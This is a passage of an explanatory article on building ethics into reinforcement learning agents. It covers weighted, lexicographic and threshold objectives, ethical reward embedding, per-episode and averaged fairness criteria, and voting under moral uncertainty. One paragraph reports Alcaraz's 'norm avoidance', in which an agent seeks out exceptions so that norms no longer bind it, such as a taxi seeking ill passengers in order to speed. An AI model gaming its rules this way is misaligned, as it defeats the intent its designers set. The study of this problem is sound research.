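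The third method is a weighted sum, task + w × ethics. The fast policy then scores 10, the balanced policy 8 + 4w, and the careful policy 5 + 6w. The fast policy scores highest when w is below 0.5, the balanced policy when w is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the careful policy when w is above 1.5. A large enough weight therefore has the same effect as the lexicographic order.

A threshold can select a policy that no weight would select. For example, if the middle policy were worth (7, 3), a threshold of 3 would select it but no weight would, just as no weight selects policy B in the ten-hour day.

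Thresholds suit low-impact agents, which have a second objective of disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. Almost every action changes something, so strict priority for low impact could keep the agent from acting at all. With a threshold, the agent first keeps its impact acceptable and then pursues the task. Slack, a related device, lets the agent fall short of the best possible value on its first objective by a fixed amount. If the task comes first, the agent can use the slack to give up some task performance and do less damage. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, mention two groups that combined slack with lexicographic ordering to limit side effects. They object that such agents cannot use ordinary single-reward algorithms, which makes learning harder. Thresholds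 are still used, for example in a 2026 comparison of training criteria in the game Craftax.

### From a moral value to a reward

The best-developed version of the weighted sum is ethical embedding, in which a designer changes an environment's rewards so that the best policy for the agent is also an ethical one. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2021) introduced it with a formal guarantee that the agent would learn to behave ethically. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia et al., 2022) added a way to derive the ethical reward from written norms, because an agent that learns by watching people picks up human habits, which may not be ethical.

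In their definition, a moral value has two parts. One is a set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The other is a function that rates actions from −1, for those that strongly demote the value, to 1, for those that strongly promote it. Norms alone would not be enough, because some actions, such as acts of charity, are good without being obligatory. Philosophers call these supererogatory. Each part of the definition produces a reward:

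- The normative reward is −1 for every norm that the agent violates, whether by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory.
- The evaluative reward equals the action's rating if the rating is positive, and 0 otherwise. An action that is blameworthy but permitted therefore costs nothing.

The ethical reward is the sum of the normative penalty and the evaluative reward. A policy is ethical if it never incurs a normative penalty and earns the highest possible evaluative return. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest task return of all ethical policies.

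This definition requires an ethical policy to collect as much praise as possible, so supererogatory actions become compulsory in practice. This removes part of the distinction between obligatory and supererogatory actions that the definition started from. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues admit that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for proving guarantees. They compare it to the assumption in game theory that rational players always maximise their utility.

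The method also assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. This assumption fails if the most praiseworthy course of action breaks a norm, for example if an agent could do the most good by stealing medicine for a sick person. Adding the two rewards would then let good deeds offset violations, so two good deeds rated 1 would outweigh one theft. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also set aside moral dilemmas in which the norms contradict each other. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That may be a reason to tolerate the machine's choice, but the method still gives no guidance in these dilemmas, where people would most want it.

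### Finding the weight

The designer now needs a weight w such that every policy that is optimal for the combined reward

task reward + w × (normative reward + evaluative reward)

is also ethical-optimal. The algorithm looks for the smallest such weight, because this keeps the environment as close as possible to the original. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add in the 2023 paper that too large a weight can make an agent disregard its own task. There are three steps:

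1. Compute the convex hull, which is in effect the convex coverage set.
2. Find the two value vectors on the hull with the highest ethical returns. The highest belongs to the ethical-optimal policies, and the other is the runner-up.
3. Choose w so that the ethical-optimal vector scores higher than the runner-up from every state.

If T and E are the task and ethical returns of the ethical-optimal policy, and T′ and E′ are those of the runner-up, the third step requires

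w > (T′ − T) / (E − E′).

In the example, this gives (8 − 5)/(6 − 4) = 1.5. The algorithm can ignore the fast policy because each step along the hull towards better ethics loses more task return per unit of ethics than the step before. The loss per unit is 0.5 from fast to balanced and 1.5 from balanced to careful. A weight large enough to justify the last step therefore also justifies the earlier ones.

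Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a sufficient weight exists in every finite MDP that has an ethical policy. Any less ethical policy that does better on the task stops outscoring the ethical policy at some weight, and the designer can take the largest of these weights. Without finiteness, a sufficient weight may not exist. If an agent could give up any amount x of ethical return to gain √x on the task, its best choice at weight w would be x = 1/(4w²), which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero.

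This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that strict priority generally has no scalar equivalent, because the embedding only has to get the top of the ranking right. If the example contained a fourth policy worth (−5, 5), the lexicographic order would rank it second, but with a weight of 2 it would score 5 and come last, behind even the fast policy, which scores 10. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that find the optimum, and it does not cover behaviour during training.

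The required weight also shows how demanding strict priority can be. If the agent had another policy worth (1, 6.1), that policy would become ethical-optimal, and the weight would have to exceed (5 − 1)/(6.1 − 6) = 40. The agent would give up four-fifths of the careful policy's task return to gain 0.1 on ethics. A designer who finds this excessive can use a threshold of 6 or a smaller weight. Either way, the designer abandons strict priority and must judge how much ethics is enough, which the lexicographic order was meant to avoid.

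### The civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a single-agent version of the public civility game. The learning agent finds rubbish in its path and can throw it aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or carry it to the bin, which takes longer. The other agent follows a fixed routine, except that at the start it has a 50% chance of standing still. The learning agent gets 20 points for being at its destination and −1 otherwise. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin.

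Three policies lie on the convex hull:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Discounting makes the ethical returns small. The experiment uses a discount factor of 0.7, so a reward of 1 that arrives four steps later is worth about 0.24. The regimented policy's ethical return is half of that, which suggests that it uses the bin in about half of the runs.

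With a weight of 7.1, an agent using Q-learning, a standard single-reward algorithm, learned the ethical policy. Its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. (The paper's account of the training gives the weight as 0.71 and the final ethical return as 2.4, but these must be slips for 7.1 and 0.24, since a weight of 0.71 would favour the unethical policy.)

The experiment confirms the theorem in a very small world with one norm and one good deed. The regimented policy already satisfies the norm. The definition of an ethical policy also requires always using the bin, which the norm does not, and this reduces the task return from 1.43 to 0.59. A designer who regards the bin as optional could choose a weight between 5.2 and 7.

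### Several values in order

The 2022 method handles one moral value. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to several values in order of priority by combining MORL with linear programming, which optimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Linear programming fits the problem because each rival policy adds one inequality that the weights must satisfy.

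A small example shows how the weights grow. Suppose a vehicle ranks safety above achievement (its own task) and achievement above comfort, and has three policies whose value vectors list the values in that order:

(9, 3, 2), (8, 7, 2), (9, 2, 8).

The first policy should win, because it ties with the third for the best safety and has better achievement. With a weight of 1 on comfort, it beats the third policy only if the weight on achievement exceeds 6. It beats the second only if the weight on safety is more than four times the weight on achievement, which means more than 24. Each additional value can further multiply the weights needed on higher-priority values.

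The 2026 study also uses an autonomous vehicle with these three values, and finds that the learned behaviour depends on their order. It uses a synthetic environment to measure how much computation the guarantee requires as the number of values increases. Knoks and Slavkovik's objections to fixed orders and to treating the agent's own task as a moral value apply to this extension. With a single moral value, neither objection applies, because the task always comes second.

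### Several learning agents

Vishwanath and colleagues found that many experiments in machine ethics concern the fair distribution of resources among several agents. Embedding is harder in such settings because the best policy for one agent can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) therefore aim for dominant policies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. An agent can learn such a policy without predicting the others' behaviour.

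A sufficient weight on the ethical objective provably exists if every agent has a policy that is best for ethics whatever the other agents do and, among its ethical policies, also best for its own task. To find the weight, the designer computes this policy for each agent with a lexicographic algorithm, calculates the weight each agent needs when all the others behave ethically, and gives every agent the largest of these weights.

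That calculation also requires that a weight that makes ethical behaviour the best response to ethical agents makes it the best response however the other agents behave. The condition suits problems that a few helpers can solve, such as rescuing a child from a pond when several people are passing. As of 2023, no general method existed for checking whether an environment has the required dominant policies.

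The test was an ethical version of the Gathering Game, in which two agents collect apples on a small grid. Each agent needs ten apples to survive, and when both reach an apple at the same time, the more efficient agent gets it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added a donation box. The task reward is 1 for gathering an apple, −1 for donating one, and −1 at every step while the agent has fewer than ten. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for trying to take an apple from the box when the agent already has enough.

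For a box with room for five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other needed 1.6, so both got 2.6. The weights for boxes of one and 15 apples were 2.2 and 1.9. The agents trained for 60,000 episodes and then played 50 test games of 400 steps, with these average results:

| Environment | Less efficient agent's apples | More efficient agent's apples | Apples left in box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
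|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| Box holds 1 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Box holds 5 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Box holds 15 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

The Gini ratio measures inequality, from 0 when both agents have the same number of apples to 1 when one agent has them all. Survival improved greatly, but the fall in inequality from the smallest box to the largest is less impressive than it looks, because both agents end up with fewer apples when the box is larger. The rest stay in the box, since an agent with enough to survive may not take them. The ethical reward is given for donating whether or not anyone benefits, so the agents learned to donate regardless.

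As this illustrates, the method in general depends on the designer to supply the right values and rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that agents will pursue an incorrect ethical reward as if it were morally good, and recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application. Learning the rewards or weights from people would shift this responsibility but not remove it. The designer can, however, choose the units freely. The researchers prove that multiplying the normative or the evaluative reward by a positive number leaves the target policies unchanged, because the algorithm adjusts the weight to compensate. For example, the agent would behave the same way if donating earned 2.34 instead of 0.7. Strict priority avoids comparing the scales of ethics and the task, because it needs no exchange rate between them.

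Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also compared embedding with agents that receive the two rewards separately and apply a lexicographic rule themselves. When these agents put ethics first, both survived, but the more efficient one finished with about five fewer apples than under embedding. When they put their own task first, only the efficient agent survived. The researchers conclude that designers should build the priority into the environment, since they may not control which algorithm each agent uses. This is a good argument for a single combined reward, but it assumes the agents maximise the reward the designer gives them. An owner who can choose an agent's algorithm may also be able to change its reward.

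These early experiments were small. The 2023 game had only 18,432 states per agent, after a simplification that discarded information, and training still took 24 hours for each environment. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have since replaced the exact calculations with approximations based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, and tested them on a larger Gathering Game. The approximations make bigger problems feasible, but they lack the exact guarantee because a neural network may not find the optimal policy.

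### Reasons in place of rewards

A different objection applies even if the designer chooses the right rewards and the agent learns the best policy. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, reasons explain why someone ought to do something, justify the action and guide the person who acts. A reward can guide an agent, but it does not identify the fact that made the action right. Rewards are also numbers, and different kinds of reasons may not add up the way numbers do. An agent that relies on a reward can justify its action only by saying that it maximised the reward.

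Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis, builds an agent that reasons from morally relevant facts to obligations. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could push into dangerous water, and people already drowning. It uses default rules, which hold unless something overrides them:

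- If someone is in the water, rescue them.
- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.

A priority order settles conflicts between the rules. The agent does not know all of this at the start. If it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, points out that it had a reason to help, and the agent adds the missing rule. Separate modules then turn the obligations into behaviour. A filter can block actions that would push someone off the bridge, while a neural network learns to carry out a rescue.

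The rules can also apply in new situations that contain the same morally relevant facts. An embedding weight does not carry over in this way, because the weight of 7.1 in the civility game depends on that game's distances and rewards. In Dargasz's first experiments, the prototype learned rules from feedback and acted on them, and a comparison with an agent trained in an ethical environment was encouraging. The experiments also revealed limitations in the architecture.

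Defenders of embedding can reply that their method also starts from explicit norms, and that the reasons disappear only when the penalties are added up. A system that recorded which norm produced each penalty could explain much of its behaviour. The reason-based agent also needs someone, the moral judge, to supply its morality. And a fixed order between two rules is as rigid as a fixed order between two rewards. If rescue ranks first, the agent may push one person into the water to save another, which Dargasz considers arguably justifiable. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue someone. A fixed order also takes no account of how likely the rescue is to succeed. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as an objection, and suggests that future agents could use expected outcomes to decide which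 reason comes first.

In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) combines the two approaches in a pipeline meant to complement existing methods. Advisors representing different stakeholders, such as a vehicle's user, its manufacturer and the police, put forward arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. An argument can defeat a norm, and a further argument can reinstate it. The reinforcement learning agent then learns its task under the advisors' supervision, using a variant of lexicographic ordering to help choose its actions. Because writing down every exception by hand would be laborious, Alcaraz also provides an algorithm that extracts arguments from data.

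When reasons can create exceptions to a norm, an agent can learn to seek out those exceptions to avoid having to comply. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. For example, if a speed limit does not apply when a passenger is ill, a taxi could learn to seek out ill passengers so that it can drive faster. It would never break an applicable norm, so a penalty for violations would not discourage it. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce the problem and tests them in situations that vary in whether the agent causes the exception or merely encounters it, and in whether it can reach its goal while complying fully.

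## Should ethical trade-offs be judged on average or in every episode?

A designer who sets an ethical threshold must also decide whether it applies to the average over episodes or to every episode. An agent that commits no violations in nine episodes and ten in the tenth averages one per episode, so it meets a limit of one on average but exceeds it in the tenth episode. The same choice arises with any non-linear scalarisation function, which the designer can apply either to the average return or to the return of each episode.

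### Two orders of calculation

Let G be the return vector of one episode, u the scalarisation function and E the average over episodes. The two criteria are

scalarised expected returns (SER) = u(E[G])

expected scalarised returns (ESR) = E[u(G)]

If u is linear, the two are equal, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If u is non-linear, they can differ. In the example of the ten-hour day, taking the minimum of the two clients' returns gives these scores:

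| Policy | Return in one episode | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip between A and C | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The coin flip is the best policy under SER and ties for worst under ESR. Each of the other three policies has the same return in every episode, so its score is the same under both criteria.

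SER and ESR can also disagree under functions other than the minimum. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, add the logarithms of two returns, which ranks outcomes by the product of the returns. In their example, the product is 9 for two of the actions and 16 for a third. A coin flip between the first two has average returns whose product is 25, so it is best under SER, while the third action is best under ESR. The minimum and the sum of logarithms are both concave, meaning that the average of two vectors scores at least as high as the average of their scores. A policy's SER score is therefore never below its ESR score, and the gap is how much variation between episodes lowers the ESR score.

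The appropriate criterion depends on how people experience the results. *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) recommends ESR for a medical treatment that a patient will undergo only once, since the patient gets one outcome and not the average. In its commuting example, SER suits someone who wants to stay within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time, while ESR suits someone who can't be late on any day.

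### What an ESR agent has to remember

As the choice between (4, 4) and (0, 5) showed, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected, so an ESR agent has to keep track of them.

Accrued-reward methods add the reward vector collected so far to the state, usually together with the time step. The agent can then learn to act differently in the same situation after different histories. A single reward at the end of the episode would give it little information about which actions helped, so Kim and colleagues reward each step with the change it makes to the score:

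reward for a step = u(total after the step) − u(total before the step)

When the agent adds these rewards up, the intermediate terms cancel and only u(G) remains, apart from a constant. The delivery firm, for example, maximises the smaller of its two clients' totals. The first delivery leaves the smaller total at 0, so its reward is 0. A second delivery, to the other client, raises the smaller total to 1, so its reward is 1. The rewards sum to the correct value of 1, whereas scoring each delivery separately gave 0.

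With this reward, ordinary single-reward algorithms can optimise ESR, although the cancellation is exact only without discounting. Other methods use the accrued reward differently. For example, Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which Deschamps and colleagues list, adds accrued and future rewards together inside its learning update.

Under SER, a policy that looks only at the current state is good enough if it may randomise, but the agent can't evaluate an action in isolation. If the agent maximises the minimum, an extra hour for the first client is valuable only if that client is worse off on average, which depends on the rest of the policy. Kim and colleagues therefore optimise the occupancy measure, which describes the whole policy.

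### Fair chances or fair outcomes?

The disagreement over the coin flip is older than MORL. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to object to John Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the objection with a hospital that has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should hold a lottery rather than give the kidney directly to the first patient. But one patient gets the kidney either way, and it is equally good whichever patient that is, so a theory that evaluates only final outcomes has to rank the lottery and the direct gift equally.

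ESR has this consequence for any function of the patients' returns, because the lottery's score is the average of two equal scores. When SER uses the minimum, the lottery scores half a kidney and the direct gift scores 0. SER can therefore represent a concern for fair chances, and ESR a concern for fair outcomes.

Each criterion conflicts with a principle that seems hard to give up. Bradley and Stefánsson state the two principles roughly as follows:

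- State Dominance: if one option's outcome is at least as good as another's however chance turns out, the first option is at least as good overall.
- Ex Ante Pareto: if one option gives every person better prospects than another, the first option is better overall.

SER with the minimum violates State Dominance because it can select a policy whose outcome is certain to score lower than the alternative's. The coin flip's outcome scores 0 however the coin lands, and B's scores 4, yet SER ranks the coin flip above B. If the clients care only about their expected hours, ESR violates Ex Ante Pareto because it can rank a policy above one that everyone affected prefers. Both clients expect 5 hours from the coin flip and 4 from B, yet ESR ranks B above the coin flip.

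A sum of utilities avoids both problems. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981), Myerson proves that a linearity condition and Pareto optimality together leave only utilitarian rules. The linearity condition can be interpreted as requiring the same choice whether society evaluates welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. This is the social-choice counterpart of SER and ESR agreeing for linear functions. Anyone who wants a non-linear rule has to choose whether to apply it on average or in every episode.

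One defence of Harsanyi against Diamond comes from the philosopher John Broome, who argued that if a fair procedure is valuable, the description of the outcome should include it. Getting a kidney through a lottery is then a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. A designer could do this by adding a reward component that records whether the agent held a lottery, and ESR could then favour lotteries too. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but point out that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them. They propose treating chances as goods that people can value for their own sake.

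Harsanyi asked why an official lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery" of birth and life history. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that society should randomise only between equally good options. If nature has already given one person a better chance, the options may no longer be equally good, and another lottery could make things worse.

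Another objection is that the argument for flipping a coin seems to apply again after the flip, so the planner would keep flipping forever. Epstein and Segal reply that the loser has already had a fair chance, and that a consistent planner takes this into account. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second 1. Social welfare is the product of the two people's utilities. The best plan is to flip a coin for health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7. After the flip, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, for a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would instead yield 10 and 3, for a product of 30. A planner who maximised the product again after the flip would therefore abandon the plan, while one who adjusts the welfare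 function for the loser's earlier chance would keep to it.

An SER agent that replans during an episode has the same problem. Like an ESR agent, it needs to remember what people have received, but it also needs to remember what they could have received.

People's judgements shift in a similar way. In an experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, subjects most often chose fair chances before the uncertainty was resolved and fair outcomes afterwards. A designer who asks people which criterion they prefer may therefore get different answers depending on when they are asked.

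Diamond's case is persuasive because the patients have equal claims to something they can't share. But it gives little support to averaging when an agent harms others to do better at its own task, since good conduct in one episode doesn't compensate a victim in another.

### Four training methods in Craftax

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, test the difference in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and develops its technology. One reward component is the game's own reward. The other is −10 for each step with a violation, which three dilemmas define differently:

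- No Killing: the agent kills a passive creature, such as a cow. It could grow plants for food instead.
- Sustainability: the agent collects more than eight units of wood in an episode, and each further unit is a violation.
- Proportional Force: the agent kills a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

The study compares four training methods:

- Scalar penalties: the agent maximises the sum of the two rewards. Depending on the version, the episode ends at the first violation, ends at the fourth, or continues regardless.
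- Linear weights: the agent maximises a weighted sum, with one of five weights on ethics between 0.1 and 10.
- Lagrangian constraint: the agent maximises its game return while keeping its average number of violations within a budget. The penalty rises during training when the average is over budget and falls when it is under.
- ESR: the agent maximises a smoothed thresholded ordering of each episode's totals.

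With a budget of one violation, an episode with a game return of 34 scores 34 with no violations, about 33 with one and about −2 with two. Under a weighted sum, the second violation would lower the score by no more than the first. ESR still averages these scores over episodes, so the agent would accept a small risk of exceeding the budget in exchange for a large enough gain elsewhere.

All methods used the same neural network and learning algorithm, and each run lasted a billion steps. There were 183 runs, including variants and controls, with three random seeds per setting. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same environment, where a detector counted violations without penalizing them or ending the episode. They did not rely on the game's achievement flags because these record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, which would have hidden the worst episodes.

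The methods were indistinguishable when judged by averages. An agent without ethical training had a mean return of 37.1 on No Killing and killed a passive creature in 95% of episodes. Reducing violations to almost zero lowered the return by about 16%, to about 31, under every method.

Comparing averages could not have shown that an ESR agent was better than well-trained agents with linear weights. Mean return and mean violations are both linear functions of the occupancy measure, so the achievable combinations form a convex set. Linear weights can reach every point on the Pareto front of this set, if policies are mixed where they tie. No other objective can go beyond that front, so if an ESR agent seemed to do so, it would only mean that the researchers had trained the other agents badly.

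The same averages can, however, come from very different distributions of violations over episodes. Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar mean returns on No Killing, using about 2,400 episodes for each:

| Method | Mean return | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes | Episodes with more than one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESR, budget of 1 per episode | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
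| Lagrangian, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| Linear, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |

The comparison with linear weights overstates the advantage of ESR. Singh and colleagues consider it generous to the linear agent, which had a higher return. But a higher return on this frontier goes with more violations, and the linear agent committed them at almost twice the ESR agent's rate per step. Some of its bad episodes therefore result from a more permissive trade-off rather than from averaging. The Lagrangian agent is a better comparison because its return and violation rate were nearly the same as the ESR agent's, and the difference there is statistically significant but small. The ESR agent also still caused harm, using its allowance of one kill in about half of its episodes.

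To test whether ESR agents do better only because they can see their accrued rewards, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained with linear weights. One such agent, with a mean return of 32.5, averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary linear agent with a return of 32.9. The ESR agent had a higher return and fewer violations in its worst episodes than either linear agent, so the extra information does not explain its advantage.

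Staying within the budget in every episode did not lower the return more than staying within it on average. With a budget of one violation, the ESR agent lost 2.9 points of return relative to the unconstrained agent and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Raising the ESR budget to two or four violations didn't increase the return, but it raised the average in the worst tenth of episodes to 1.50 and 2.10, respectively.

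On Sustainability, the gap between ESR and the Lagrangian was larger. At a mean return of about 34.5, the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations under ESR and 3.73 under the Lagrangian. The share of episodes with more than one violation was 10% under ESR and 55% under the Lagrangian. This evidence is weaker, however. The ESR agent received a small penalty even for violations within its budget, and on this dilemma the penalty nearly cancelled the benefit of a violation, so the agent had little reason to use the budget. One seed also collapsed.

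The Proportional Force dilemma did not test the methods, because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance. But it exposed a weakness in a variant of ESR that learned its scalarisation function from ranked pairs of episodes. None of the episodes for this dilemma contained more than one violation, and the learned function ranked three violations above one.

The study covers a single environment with three seeds per setting. Most runs used a discount factor of 0.99, which made the step-by-step rewards for ESR inexact and shifted returns by up to 3 or 4 points.

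### When averaging is the right standard

Singh and colleagues don't recommend ESR for every constraint. If an agent has a long-run power or bandwidth budget, low use in one episode makes up for high use in another, so the average is the right target and a simpler method such as the Lagrangian is enough.

For trade-offs between people, the average is most meaningful when the same people are affected repeatedly. If the agent flips a coin every morning to choose between the same two clients, each receives about five hours a day in the long run, but nobody receives the average if the clients are different every day. Even regular clients may not wait for their share to even out. Deschamps and colleagues note that a customer who gets no deliveries for a whole episode could end the contract.

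Under ESR, choosing the length of an episode also means deciding how long one person may wait while another benefits. If an episode is one day, B is the best policy in the table. If it is 30 days, alternating between A and C is better than B for both clients.

Some harms depend on more than one timescale. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulate three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units of exposure a day and 400 a month. The most skilled employee absorbs about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is acceptable for one day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. An agent that scored each day separately mostly kept employees on the tasks that matched their skills. An ESR agent rotated them so that everyone's monthly total stayed near 400, although some daily doses were too high. An SER agent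 protected two employees and sacrificed the least experienced one.

Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores, and the resulting agent sacrificed the same employee even more. They take this as a sign that the company needs more staff or better protection. The scoring function probably contributed too, because it levels off at high doses, so extra exposure for someone already far over the limit barely changes the score. Each criterion also used a different learning algorithm, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the criteria alone.

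Kim and colleagues combine the two levels differently, by applying one function to each episode, averaging the results, and then applying a second function to the averages. In the ten-hour day, the first function could be the square root of each client's hours, to represent diminishing benefits, and the second could be the minimum. A and C then score 0, the coin flip scores about 1.6 and B scores 2. The coin flip therefore ranks above giving the whole day to one client, as Diamond's argument requires, but below dividing the day.

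## How can an agent act when moral theories disagree?

After settling how to score returns, a designer still has to decide what the rewards should measure, and moral theories disagree about that. Utilitarianism counts a harm the same however it comes about, while many deontological theories treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. A designer who is unsure which theory is right can assign each theory a credence and its own component of the reward vector, but then needs a rule for choosing an action from the scores and credences.

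### Expected choice-worthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) distinguish moral uncertainty from uncertainty about facts. In their example, Alice has £20, which could buy a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She can know exactly what the money would do and still not know whether she ought to donate it.

Several philosophers, including Ted Lockhart and William MacAskill, argue that one should handle this much like uncertainty about facts, by maximising an expected value. The quantity to maximise is choice-worthiness, which means the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory. If Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Wᵢ(a) is the choice-worthiness of action a under that theory, the expected choice-worthiness of a is

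C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + …

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) illustrates the rule with a lie that would avoid a moment of awkwardness. The agent has a credence of 1/3 in Kantian ethics, which assigns a choice-worthiness of 10 to telling the truth and −100 to lying, and 2/3 in utilitarianism, which assigns 1 to telling the truth and 2 to lying. Telling the truth has an expected choice-worthiness of 4 and lying has −32. The agent should therefore tell the truth, even though it thinks the theory that favours lying is twice as likely to be correct.

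This is linear scalarisation with credences as weights. It assumes that −100 on the Kantian scale and 2 on the utilitarian scale are in the same unit. A version of the trolley problem shows what happens without that assumption. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or push a large man onto the track, which harms him but stops the trolley.

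| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 |
| Nothing | −5 | 0 |

The utilitarian score counts the people harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, with a larger penalty for pushing. If c is the credence in utilitarianism, pushing has an expected choice-worthiness of 3c − 4, switching has −1 − c, and doing nothing has −5c. Switching is best when c is between 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying the deontological scores by 10 changes none of that theory's judgements, but switching is then best only when c is between about 0.77 and 0.97.

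It is hard to see what could determine the right exchange rate between two theories' units of value. MacAskill and colleagues compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the gain is 9 units to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, it is still 9 to a utilitarian but about 0.54 to a prioritarian. Equating the two values makes one prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second, and neither theory provides a basis for choosing between these rates.

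Another difficulty is that deontology may not supply numbers at all. Knoks and Slavkovik note that right and wrong, unlike good and bad, do not come in degrees. Reasons do come in degrees, so a deontologist can accept that pushing is worse than switching, but whoever wrote the table decided that it is exactly four times as bad.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use a principle of proportional say, which requires a theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. They first combine any theories that share a scale by expected choice-worthiness, then apply a voting method to the resulting theories.

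Their first method, Nash voting, trains a separate voter for each theory. All voters start an episode with the same budget. At every step, each voter gives each available action a positive or negative vote, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The agent multiplies each vote by the credence in that voter's theory, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Each voter learns to maximise its own theory's return, so training aims at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no voter could do better by changing its strategy alone.

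The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets so that splitting a theory into versions doesn't give it more influence. Suppose instead that credences of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism set the budgets, and that a vote of size v costs v². The deontological voter can then cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 and loses to the utilitarian's √0.6 ≈ 0.77. But if we split deontology into two versions, each with a credence of 0.2, their voters together cast 2√0.2 ≈ 0.89 and win, although nobody's moral opinion has changed. Ecoffet and Lehman also found that training was more stable when a vote cost its absolute size, so they used that cost in their main experiments.

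Strategic voting is a concern here because the voters learn how to win, whereas it is not when a designer calculates the reward components. In a one-off decision, a voter has no reason to save any of its budget, so it spends everything even if its theory ranks one action only slightly above another. With two theories, the vote always selects the action ranked highest by the theory with the higher credence.

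### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method removes the strategy by calculating each theory's votes directly from its scores. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return that theory i expects if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its compromise policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of these values over the k available actions. The method measures how far apart a theory's scores typically are:

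σᵢ² = average over states of (1/k) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

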